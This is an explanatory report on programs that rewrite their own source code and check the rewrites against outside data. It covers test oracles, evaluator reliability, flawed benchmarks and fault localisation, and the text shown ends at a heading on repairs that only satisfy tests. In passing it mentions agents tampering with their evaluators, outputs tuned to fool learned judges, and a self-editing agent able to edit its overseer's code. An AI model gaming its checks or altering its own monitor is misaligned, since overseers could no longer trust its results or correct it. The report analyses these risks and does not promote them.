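# Self-improving programs that test their own code against outside data and repair it

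## What the proposal is and what its terms mean

A self-improving program changes its own source code, the written instructions a computer follows, to perform its task better. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, called such software "a dream of computer scientists since the inception of the field". It remained mostly unrealised for decades because few programs could write useful code outside narrow settings. Language models now can, and the literature has grown sharply. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. The quarterly count in their main search rose from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026, though they warn that the search favours recent work.

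The proposal is for a program to correct its own source code using outside data, meaning observations or test results that it did not produce and cannot alter. The program reads its code, collects outside data and compares its outputs with them. Where the two disagree, it looks for the code responsible, writes a replacement (a rewrite) and tests the altered version on more outside data. An acceptance rule determines whether the rewrite stays. That completes one round, and the next starts from whichever version was kept. Some systems also archive earlier versions and may start a later round from one of those.

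### One round, with invented numbers

Everything in this example is made up. A courier company runs a program that predicts how many minutes each delivery will take. The program sets its last 200 predictions beside the times that the drivers' scanners recorded, and finds that it missed by 14 minutes on average. That figure alone gives no hint of the cause. So the program sorts the misses by hour, by driver, by distance and by day of the week, and the last of these turns something up. The 160 weekday predictions missed by 5 minutes on average, and the 40 Saturday ones by 50. (160 × 5 plus 40 × 50 makes 2,800 minutes, and 2,800 over 200 deliveries is 14.)

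In its code, the program finds a function (a named block of code that does one job) that converts distance into driving time. The function looks up traffic speeds by hour of the day in a table that contains only weekday speeds. On Saturdays, a street market closes two bridges, which slows the vans. The program has no information about the market, but it can work out the vans' Saturday speeds from the recorded times alone. It writes a new version of the function with a separate table for Saturdays.

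The program waits for 200 fresh deliveries, which happen to have the same mix of days, and runs both versions of the function on them. It doesn't reuse the 200 deliveries it has just studied, because a function that merely stored those recorded times would have zero error on them and still fail to predict new ones. On the fresh deliveries, the old version's average error is again 14 minutes. The new version's is 5 minutes on weekdays and 10 on Saturdays, or 6 overall. The acceptance rule is to keep any rewrite that lowers the average error on fresh records, so the program keeps this one.

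### Three claims inside "it improved itself"

The program repaired a fault. The error fell by more than half on records that were not used to write the repair, and it fell on the day where the fault lay. If self-improvement means only this, the example is a clear case of it.

A stronger claim is that the program also became better at tasks the repair did not target. The fresh records are no evidence for that, because they come from the same town, vans and market. To find out, the company would have to test the new version in a second town, or on waiting times at a clinic, without any further repair. A gain that carries over to other tasks in this way is called transfer. A Saturday table would probably show none, and in a town with quiet Saturdays it would make the predictions worse. A function that re-estimates its speeds from the last month's records, day by day, might have done better,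 because it would adapt to the market here and to different conditions elsewhere. Yet both rewrites could have scored the same 6 minutes on the fresh records, and the acceptance rule would then have given no reason to choose the function over the table.

The strongest claim is that the program became better at making repairs. This round did not change the improver, the part of the program that writes the rewrites, and driving times have nothing to do with sorting errors or editing code. A fair test would give the old and new versions the same fifty broken programs and the same computing time, then count the repairs each made. Here the counts would match, apart from chance. They could differ by more than that only if a rewrite changed the improver, for instance by making it sort misses by every field in the records instead of the four it started with.

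Progress could compound only if the improver itself got better. If the program needs 10 rounds to find and fix each fault and the improver never changes, fifty repairs take 500 rounds. If each repair also makes the improver 10 per cent faster, the second repair takes 10/1.1, or about 9.1 rounds, the third takes about 8.3, and n repairs take a total of 110 × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) rounds. Ten repairs then take about 68 rounds and fifty take about 109, and the total stays below 110 however many repairs are made.

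The explosion in that sum comes entirely from the assumption and is fragile. If the program repairs the easy faults first, and each fault is 10 per cent harder to find than the one before, the two effects cancel and the total returns to 500. A second problem is that from the 26th repair on, the formula allows less than one round per repair. A round lasts as long as its data take to arrive, and rewriting the program can't make them arrive sooner.

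The claims are easy to separate in the delivery program because predicting and programming are different jobs. When an agent's task is to repair code, doing the task and editing itself are nearly the same job, which is why researchers place their hopes in self-editing coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. That overlap also makes it easy to read too much into a higher score, since the agent may have become better at repair in general or may have picked up a habit that suits the particular repairs in the test.

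### The parts of a present-day system

In the systems of 2025 and 2026, a language model reads the code, guesses the cause of a fault and writes the replacement. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts over many examples until the outputs come close to what the trainers reward. A program can open the file that holds the weights, but people usually can't identify which weights cause a particular error. A fault in source code, however, is usually in one or a few lines that a programmer can read and change.

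The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber doesn't draw this border. He holds that a network's weights are its program, and from 1992 he published designs for networks that could read and modify their own weights, as he recounts in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020). A machine can indeed rewrite numbers as easily as text, but weights aren't legible in the way code is, and the loop described above begins with reading the code.

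A model by itself only produces answers. To get it to do things, programmers surround it with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that assembles its instructions (prompts), lets it call tools such as a search engine or a code runner, stores notes for later and controls what happens next. Many writers call this a "harness". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold that lets it act and receive the results. Chen and colleagues likewise count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

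They also note that both people and the agent itself can inspect and edit the scaffold, and they regard the agent's own edits as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. An agent can therefore improve itself in this sense without changing its weights. If a coding agent doubles its score by editing its scaffold, it has found a better way to use the same model.

An evaluator is whatever turns an output into a score or a verdict. In the delivery example, it subtracts recorded minutes from predicted minutes. For code, it is often a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and check the results. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for evaluators that are guaranteed to be sound, such as a formal proof checker, and "judge" for those without that guarantee, such as a second language model that grades outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an evaluator,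 so that different systems' scores can be compared.

Nearly every such score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. The courier company presumably wants customers to be at home when the van comes. Average error in minutes is a close proxy for that, but it gives equal weight to a prediction that is 20 minutes too late and one that is 20 minutes too early. The late prediction is worse, because the customer is still out when the driver rings.

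Held-out data are outside data that played no part in writing or selecting the rewrites. The 200 fresh deliveries are held-out while the program is writing its Saturday table. Once they are used to decide whether to keep the table, they have played a part in selection, and an unbiased estimate of the kept version's performance needs another fresh batch. The British mathematician I. J. Good raised the same underlying worry in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He observed that a chess program might occasionally beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, and called that "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the first rank before every game, subject to a rule about the bishops, which gives 1,440 distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless without changing what makes good chess.

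### What "intelligence" covers

Discussions of self-improving programs tend to end in claims about intelligence, and evidence can test those claims only if the word has a modest meaning. In this report, intelligence means how well a system scores on many different kinds of problem, including kinds that nobody prepared it for. By that standard, the delivery program gained no intelligence from its Saturday table, because it got better at only one task.

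The definition doesn't cover whether the system understands anything or has experiences, and it excludes work that no one knows how to score. The result also depends on who chose the range of tasks. Good mentions another common definition, the ability to adapt to new circumstances. A benchmark measures that ability only to the extent that its tasks are new to the system.

It also leaves out the choice of problems, which may be the largest omission in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while deciding which problems matter remained a bottleneck. They divide that bottleneck into two parts. One is checking whether a research direction succeeded, which a better evaluator could help with. The other is "choosing what deserves evaluation at all", which a score can't settle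 because someone has to choose what to evaluate before anything can be scored.

### Good, Schmidhuber and the seed AI

Good described the central idea in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In a fuller version from 1963 and 1964, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

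Good's short argument starts with a machine that already outdoes every human engineer, rather than a program that reaches that level by fixing its own faults, so the ability to make better improvers is part of his definition. He deliberately left open how to build such a machine, promising "no blueprint". He considered the objection that a machine of merely human intelligence would be pointless, since human brains are cheaper to produce in the usual way. He replied that it seemed "fairly probable" that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

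In his paper, outside data play a part early on, when humans design and train the first machine. That machine would learn from experience through reward and punishment, much as a child does, and its education would be easier if it were something of a robot, because a robot's activity is concrete. Its human designers would proceed by theory and experiment. Once machines take over the designing, the explosion argument includes no step in which a machine tests whether its successor is better, and it doesn't allow for the time such a test would take.

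Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), addresses how to improve the improver itself. He proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and that it should not stop at one level of improvement. The method was to apply the system's initial strategies to themselves, which requires a self-representation that lets the system inspect and change all its relevant parts. One of his designs applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by varying them and keeping the fitter ones, to itself, so that the breeding method also evolved, as did the method for breeding breeding methods, and so on. In his 2020 account, he insists that this kind of learning to learn is much more than transfer from one set of training examples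 to another. The same distinction applies to the delivery program, which could do well in a second town without becoming a better repairer.

Schmidhuber (2017) called his thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" and Good's remarks informal. That may be fair as a claim about designs, but the thesis's experimental results were thin. According to its abstract, the experiments were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference", and the computers of the day fell clearly short of what the second of his two approaches required. He went further than Good on outside data. His design requires some "evolutionary pressure" to force the system to organise itself in a way that makes sense in its environment, so it includes a signal from outside. The abstract does not specify how much of that signal the system needs, or how to keep chance successes from being mistaken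 for real ones. His later work addressed which changes a system should keep, most famously with the Gödel machine, which requires a mathematical proof that a rewrite is useful.

The phrase "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. In a November 1999 mailing-list exchange titled *Re: seed AI*, he said he had coined it and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His correspondent, Rob Harris, asked how anyone would make a program "understand", a reasonable question, since the definition depends on that word. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected a seed AI to enhance itself to the point "where it can decide what to do next". The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, adds that the program would start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond over many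 iterations, without human intervention, and that success would depend on the starting conditions.

Of the three earlier ideas, seed AI is the closest to the proposal because it specifically involves rewriting source code and starts from a weak system. It is also the least explicit about evidence. A program can understand its own code and still lack data showing that a market closes two bridges on Saturdays. In *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the first milestones for a seed AI are for its parts to work in isolation and then to work together to produce a single thought that the designers have scripted in advance. Neither requires a comparison with anything outside the program.

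Chen and colleagues' recent definition of self-improvement includes the check, describing it as producing a better version of oneself or one's outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". They distinguish bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement and nothing outside stays fixed. The proposed program fits neither description exactly, because it may rewrite its improver, which is part of that machinery, but cannot change the outside data. Nearly all the papers in Chen and colleagues' survey concern bounded self-refinement. Across these papers, systems demonstrate more improvement when the check is stronger, with a model's assessment of its own work at the weak end and formal proof checkers at the strong end.

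## Using outside observations to detect errors

The delivery program detected its Saturday fault by comparing predicted times with recorded ones. This was easy because each scanner record gave the actual time the program had tried to predict. Most observations are harder to use. To decide whether one reveals an error, a program needs an expected value and a rule for how far the observation may differ from it, and people usually have to supply both.

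The rule for comparing an answer with outside data can matter as much as the data, because a rule that is too strict rejects some right answers and one that is too loose accepts some wrong ones. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four sets of problems, each of which needed a different rule. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, the model's grid had to match the hidden solution exactly. An answer to a programming-competition problem had to pass every test case (up to 16 per problem) within a time limit. An answer to an olympiad mathematics problem was accepted if either of two checking programs found that it matched the reference. For language puzzles, the check ignored capitalization and some differences in brackets and quotation marks.

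### Where the observations come from

A prepared test suite is the fastest way to check code. The program can run hundreds of cases in seconds, but the results cover only those cases. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, scored models' short Python programs on the usual tests and then on a much larger hidden set. In one condition, small models passed the usual tests on 42 tasks, but on 16 of those no solution also passed the larger set.

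Some predictions can't be checked until the outcome is known. A courier company can compare a predicted delivery time with the scanner record within hours, while a bank may need years to learn whether a borrower repays. The program has to store each prediction with its inputs and the version of the code that made it, or it can't later identify which version was wrong. Some outcomes are never observed. If the courier company refuses every job with a predicted time above 90 minutes, it never finds out which of those predictions were too high.

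Live measurements, such as response times, memory use and crash counts, arrive continuously while a system runs. They rarely come with a right answer, so the program compares them with a target or with their usual range. This detects changes, which may or may not be errors. For example, either a bad rewrite of the code or snowy roads could make deliveries suddenly take 20 per cent longer.

An experiment can separate those explanations. On the same snowy day, the program could randomly assign half the vans to the old route planner and the rest to the new one, then compare the two groups. It can also choose the inputs most likely to expose a fault, such as Saturday trips across the river, instead of waiting for them to occur. The drawback is that some parcels are delivered using the worse planner.

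### The autonomic-computing cycle

Engineers had a standard design for this loop long before language models could repair code. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to configure and maintain. They proposed systems that manage themselves according to goals set by human administrators. Each component, such as a database or server, would have a manager program that monitors it, analyses the measurements, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge at every stage.

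Suppose an administrator wants a web server to answer within 200 milliseconds. The manager program records response times (monitor), finds that they have risen to 900 milliseconds because the memory is full (analyse), decides to move half the traffic to a second machine (plan) and moves it (execute). It then monitors response times again to check whether the change worked.

Kephart and Chess also wanted such systems to heal themselves. The software would diagnose a fault from its log files, look for a known patch, install it and test again. If no patch existed, it would alert a human programmer. The main difference between their proposal and the systems of 2026 is that a coding agent can now attempt the programmer's part. A person still sets the target of 200 milliseconds, however, and for many programs nobody can state an equivalent target.

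### The oracle problem

Software testers call any source of right answers a test oracle. The oracle problem is that a program can find an error only where it has an oracle, and for many tasks it has none. Reading the code more carefully doesn't solve this. The delivery program's function did exactly what its programmer intended, but its table of speeds didn't match actual speeds in the town, and the code contained no record of those speeds to check the table against.

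Crashes are easy to recognize as errors, because a program that halts partway is wrong whatever it was supposed to compute. Testers have several substitutes for an oracle to detect other errors.

A specification states conditions that every output must meet. The delivery program's specification might require that no predicted time be shorter than the distance divided by the speed limit. This would rule out impossible predictions, but a prediction of 20 minutes for a trip that takes 70 could still meet the requirement. If the specification is formal, a proof checker can sometimes establish that the code meets it for every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do. But code that is proven to meet a flawed specification can still be wrong. For example, the faulty function would have met a specification that required it to use the speeds in the table.

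A second implementation is another program written for the same job. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, though this doesn't show which. Agreement is weak evidence when both could share a mistake. For example, two delivery programs that both use weekday speeds would agree every Saturday and both be wrong. The risk is greatest when one language model writes both the code and the tests, because the tests tend to share the code's errors. Chen and colleagues describe CoSPlay, a system for this situation that keeps a population of programs and a population of tests and uses each to debug the other.

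Testers can also check relations between outputs, called metamorphic relations, without knowing the correct output for any input. For example, adding a stop to a route should never reduce the predicted travel time. This check misses any error that preserves the relation, so a program that doubled every predicted time would still pass.

People can account for conditions that nobody has written down. A dispatcher who knows about the street market could see at a glance that the Saturday predictions were absurd. But people are slow and expensive, disagree with one another, and tend to approve what looks plausible.

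In some follow-up experiments, İşcan assigned each kind of evidence a level of trust: 1 for a failed test, 0.95 for a violated relation and 0 for evidence the model had generated itself. İşcan chose these values in advance, so they reflect judgment rather than measurement. The zero is notable because a language model can easily generate unlimited criticism of its own work.

### Outside feedback against self-criticism

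*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of whether models can correct their answers by reviewing them. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. In one version, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped once they matched. GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on multiple-choice commonsense questions. In the other version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's score fell to 74.7 per cent on mathematics and 41.8 per cent on commonsense, while GPT-4's fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent on mathematics and from 82.0 to 80.0 per cent on commonsense.

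The comparison is uneven because, where the researchers stopped at the first right answer, the score could not fall and any lucky second guess raised it. The models are also three years old, and the GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which unaided self-correction still helps somewhat when the model rechecks explicit constraints rather than open-ended reasoning. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence that self-criticism can do harm, but not a reliable guide to what current models can do.

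An outside check can help in two ways. It can stop a program from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and it can provide information for repairing a wrong answer. The first helps a lot even if the check provides no useful information for repair. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, independently each time. In ten attempts it has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success. An outside check lets it stop at the first right answer and keep it, whereas without the check it has no reliable way to pick a right answer from the ten.

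Cupiał and colleagues tried to measure the repair information separately. They gave thirteen models, with between 1 and 120 billion weights, up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping when a checker accepted an answer. Between attempts, a model either received no comments, wrote comments on its own failed attempt, or received comments from another model acting as teacher. The last column below uses the best teacher for each model.

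| Problem set | Retrying alone | Own comments | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Competition programming | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Language puzzles | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

*Average gain from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.*

Retrying alone produced 43 to 56 per cent of the best teacher's gain. A model's own comments added rather little to retrying, between 1.5 and 6 points, while the best teacher added between 10 and 17. (The paper's text puts the smallest effect of a model's own comments at 0.1 points, so the language-puzzle figure is doubtful.) All three conditions used outside data, because the checker decided when to stop. The experiment therefore measures what comments add when a program already has a reliable verdict.

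The teacher column probably makes teachers look somewhat better than they are, because choosing the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. The teachers also did not always provide outside data in the sense used here. On the programming and grid problems, they saw a report of how the attempt had failed. On mathematics and the language puzzles, they saw only the problem and the failed attempt, so they could offer only a second opinion. In a separate run with four models, giving teachers the answers to the language puzzles raised the final score from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent. Giving them a reference solution to the programming problems hardly changed the results, presumably because the test reports already contained most of what they needed.

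İşcan used a stricter design, borrowed from drug trials, to study code repair. Patients can feel better just from taking a pill, so trials compare a drug with a placebo, which looks the same but has no active ingredient. The experiment used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and 290 pairings of a model with a Python task on which eight earlier attempts had all failed the usual tests. The model in each pairing then got four more attempts at the task under each of five conditions. The "test facts" were up to six specific cases in which the code had returned the wrong output, and the placebo replaced them with the same number of generic remarks about requirements. A task counted as solved only if one attempt passed both the usual tests and the larger hidden set.

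| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Its failed code and the test facts | 26 |
| The test facts alone | 15 |
| Its failed code and placebo remarks | 11 |
| Its failed code alone | 8 |

The comparison with the placebo is the most informative, because both prompts contained the failed code, the same instruction and the same number of remarks. The model solved 22 tasks only with the test facts and 7 only with the placebo, a split that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.004), so the content of the feedback mattered. But giving the model both the failed code and the test facts did no better than discarding the failed code and starting again. İşcan interprets this to mean that a small model does worse when it sees its own failed code, and that the test facts offset this effect.

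Chen and colleagues cite this experiment as support for the view that feedback works by refuting wrong programs, but their summary omits that feedback tied with fresh attempts. The tie may matter more for a self-editing program, since a fresh attempt is the simplest alternative to a repair. The result is tentative because only 9 per cent of the tasks were solved even in the best conditions, the advantage over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample of 60 tasks, and the models were tiny by current standards. A larger model may make better use of its own failed code, though the experiment doesn't show that it would.

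The content of the feedback also determines which faults a model can repair. In McAndrews (2026), *Feedback Over Form*, a model with 3 billion weights solved 46.7 per cent of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, at the first attempt, and 57.3 per cent when it could revise its code up to three times after seeing the error report. Most of the repairs fixed undefined names and faulty syntax, which the error report identifies directly. When the code ran but returned a wrong answer, the model rarely fixed it. Some of the gain may come from retrying, because the model had up to four attempts instead of one and the tests that guided its revisions also produced the score. When the process did not stop as soon as the code passed, every extra revision lowered the score because the model often broke working code, which closely fits Huang and colleagues' result.

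### Ranking the evaluators

Chen and colleagues arrange evaluators in four levels. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are at the top because they never accept an invalid proof. Tests, compilers and benchmarks come second. They are reliable but incomplete, because code can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, which are models that grade outputs, come third. They can grade only what they are competent to assess, and a program can learn to produce outputs that they grade highly even when wrong. A model's own signals, such as its confidence or the agreement among several of its answers, are at the bottom. These are very easy to obtain and apply to almost any task, but they are the easiest to satisfy without being right.

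The survey describes the link between stronger checks and greater improvement as a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". This caution is justified because proof checkers work in mathematics and on precisely specified code, where progress might be easier for other reasons, such as quick retries and unambiguous goals. A fair test would keep the task the same and change only the evaluator.

In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent. A single outside verification step in the third round increased it again. These results don't show that the later revisions were better, since text can change a great deal without becoming more correct.

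On learned judges, the survey cites SoundnessBench, which tested how well twelve leading models judge the soundness of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The models were consistently too optimistic compared with the human reviewers' scores. A program that relied on such a judge would keep rewrites it should reject.

The delivery program's scanner records don't clearly fit anywhere in the ranking. They aren't proofs or tests that someone wrote, but they measure what the program predicts. Their reliability depends on whether drivers scan parcels at the door or in a batch at the end of the street. A general ranking can't show how reliable a particular data source is, so someone has to check the source itself.

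### When the outside data are wrong

SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used test of coding agents, failed such a check. It contains 500 tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code and must write a fix that passes the tests. Human reviewers had checked the tasks, and the benchmark became a standard measure of progress after August 2024. In February 2026 its publisher, OpenAI, withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

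Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that rejected working solutions. According to a summary in Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks required function names that the task description never mentioned, and 18.8 per cent tested for unrelated features.

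Those percentages amount to about 82 faulty tasks among the 138 audited, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. An honest solver that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, not far above the best score at the time. The true ceiling is less definite, because a correct solution might happen to use the name a test expects. But a self-improving program near that score would be spending much of its effort trying to fix errors that did not exist, and a rewrite that passed the faulty tests might well make its code worse.

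The audit also found that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. Whale Alert reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini reproduced exact fixes. Such tasks are still outside data, since the agent can't alter them, but they no longer show whether it can solve a problem it hasn't seen. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Models that had scored about 70 per cent on the old benchmark scored only about 23 per cent on the public portion of the new one. Harder tasks could account for some of that drop, so it doesn't measure memorisation alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the old benchmark "Flawed".

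The tests here were wrong even though they were stable and nobody had changed them. Random noise in the scores and agents that tamper with their evaluators are separate problems. Noise matters most when a program decides whether to keep a rewrite.

### When the outside data stop helping

Accurate data can also become uninformative. The delivery program could tell from an average error of 14 minutes that something was wrong, but not what, and it made progress only after it had sorted the errors by day. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and Shanghai AI Laboratory, automates that kind of step. In their system, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 chooses new training data to improve a language model. The system's stages resemble the autonomic-computing cycle: observe, analyse and plan, then produce the data, validate them, train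 the model and evaluate the result.

The target is a fixed benchmark. The system tracks how many points it gains per 10,000 added training examples, and if the smoothed figure stays below 0.1 for three rounds, it changes what it observes. First it breaks the existing score into smaller parts. If that reveals nothing useful, it adds harder problems, choosing the hardest group in which a separate reference model still solves 20 to 60 per cent of them. If the reference model solved nearly all or nearly none, the results would give the agent little useful information. After adding harder problems, the system adds a related benchmark with a different kind of task.

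In one case, progress had stalled on two tests of reading very long documents. The total score was accurate, but it didn't show whether the model was misunderstanding the documents or running out of room to answer. When the agent broke the scores down, it found that 31 per cent of the answers were too long, so many were cut off before the end. It traced the problem to the training data, where most examples showed written reasoning before the answer but the newly added ones didn't. This mixture had made the model prone to start reasoning and never finish. The agent rewrote the new examples to include reasoning. The share of overlong answers fell to 8 per cent, and the two scores rose from 87.2 to 90.3 and from 66 to 69.

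Across eight benchmarks, each with a separate run, the average score was 73.7 with changing observations and 66.4 with the target score alone, from the same starting data and a similar amount of added data. Changing observations gave the higher score on all eight. Both averages use the best version from each run, and the target scores helped decide which data to keep, so neither average is an estimate from held-out data. This selection biases both averages, though perhaps not equally, and it is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap.

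The researchers also applied the agent's improved scaffold, without further changes, to seven other tasks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and creative writing. It averaged 42.3, compared with 35.7 for the standard scaffold with the same Claude model. This is better evidence that some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, but the new scaffold also contained edits to its prompts, tools and memory rules, so the gain doesn't show how much changing the observations helped.

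The researchers acknowledge that if a target benchmark has no harder version, no related benchmark and no informative way of splitting its score, the system falls back to monitoring a single number. The method also assumes that the target benchmark is sound, because every new version of the model is still judged against it. If a sixth of the benchmark's tests were faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, more detailed observation might help the system satisfy the faulty tests sooner.

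## Reading the source, locating the fault and writing the repair

After the delivery program detects an error, it needs its own source code to make the repair. It isn't obvious that a program can hold a complete copy of itself, because the copy would be part of the program and so would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

### A program that contains its own text

One line of Python, a common programming language, is enough to answer this objection:

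```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

Running this line prints the same line, character for character, which makes it a quine. The first half defines c, a template for the whole line with a gap (written %r) where the template itself belongs. The second half fills the gap with the template in quotation marks and prints the result. (Inside a template, Python needs %% to produce a single % sign.) The program avoids endless nesting by using one piece of text twice, as the template and as the contents of the gap.

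A programmer can write a program as if it had access to its own complete source code. This follows from the second recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. By this theorem, for any procedure Q that works on the text of a program and an input, there is a program p that does to its own text whatever Q would do to it, so that p(y) = Q(p, y) for every input y. Q might count the program's lines, or find the function that handles driving times and write a new one.

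The proof uses the same trick as the quine. Let s(x, z) be the text of program x with its first input fixed as z. Let n be a program that takes a text x and an input y and computes Q(s(x, x), y). Fixing n's first input as n's own text gives the program p = s(n, n). Running p on y is the same as running n on its own text and y, which gives Q(s(n, n), y) = Q(p, y).

Real agents get their code more simply, by opening the file that contains it. The theorem shows only that a program can in principle obtain its own code, and an agent that has its code must still find what is wrong with it.

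A related theorem by Hartley Rogers shows that any procedure for rewriting programs that always finishes must leave the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. No such procedure can therefore improve the behaviour of every program, though the exceptions may be programs with no practical use.

### Changing running code or editing a copy

A program can replace one of its functions in memory while it runs, and the change takes effect at once. Gödel Agent, a system from 2024, has tools for altering small parts of itself this way. A program can also edit its source files and start a new copy. The edits don't affect the copy already running, because it loaded the old code into memory when it started.

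Changing code while it runs is faster than editing files, but riskier. A new function may receive data that the old one left in a different format. If the program breaks the function it uses to edit code, it may be unable to undo the damage. A program that edits files keeps the old version intact, so it can run both versions on the same tests and go back if the new one is worse.

The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) rewrites its own tools, and it may try to test a new tool by calling it. But the running agent still has the old tools, so calling the tool would not test the new version. A second model, the overseer, checks on the agent about every 30 seconds. It is instructed to interrupt such a test and tell the agent to start the new version separately or write a test script.

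That agent can read and edit its whole scaffold, including its prompts, its tools and the overseer's code. It can't read the language models that write its edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, because they run on their makers' computers and the agent only exchanges text with them. Even if a model's weights were openly released, the agent couldn't read them as code. An agent could instead edit the code that trains a model, but that is a separate and much more expensive way to change itself. So for most self-editing agents, "their own source code" means the scaffold.

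### Locating a faulty line

If some tests fail and others pass, a program can start by recording which lines of code each test runs. A line that failing tests often run and passing tests seldom run is a good suspect. This method is called spectrum-based fault localisation, and the formula that repair systems commonly use to rank the lines is named Ochiai, as *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018) explains:

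score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. Suppose 4 tests fail. If all 4 of them and 2 passing tests run a line, it scores 4/√(4 × 6), or 0.82. If 3 failing tests and 9 passing tests run another line, it scores 3/√(4 × 12), or 0.43. The program would examine the higher-scoring line first.

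The formula is easier to understand when squared, because it becomes the share of failing tests that run the line (f/F) times the share of tests running the line that fail (f/(f + p)). These shares are 1 and 2/3 for the first line, and 3/4 and 1/4 for the second. A line gets a high score only if it runs in most of the failing tests and seldom runs in a passing one.

Repair systems use the ranking to limit the number of places they try to edit. *ARJA* (2017), a repair system for Java, drops every line below a minimum score and keeps at most a set number of the rest. This makes the search manageable, but the system can't repair a faulty line it has dropped.

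The method also needs a test that fails because of the fault. *SBEST* (2024) examined 60 bugs from crash reports and found such a test for only 2 of them. This is not very surprising, since developers tend to fix the faults their tests catch before users meet them. Even a failing test can hide a fault. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) points out that a test usually stops at its first failed check. If a second faulty block of code comes after that check and no other test runs it, every line in the block scores 0. A self-repairing program would find the second fault only in another round, after repairing the first.

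The formula would not locate the delivery program's fault. If each delivery counts as a test, and the 40 Saturday predictions fail while the 160 weekday ones pass, the line that looks up a speed runs in all 200 tests and scores 40/√(40 × 200), or 0.45. Every other line that runs for every delivery gets the same score, so the ranking gives no reason to suspect one over another. The program lacks a table of Saturday speeds, and the formula can't score missing code because it never runs. The program found the fault by sorting its errors by day, information that the record of executed lines doesn't contain.

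### Repairs that only satisfy the tests

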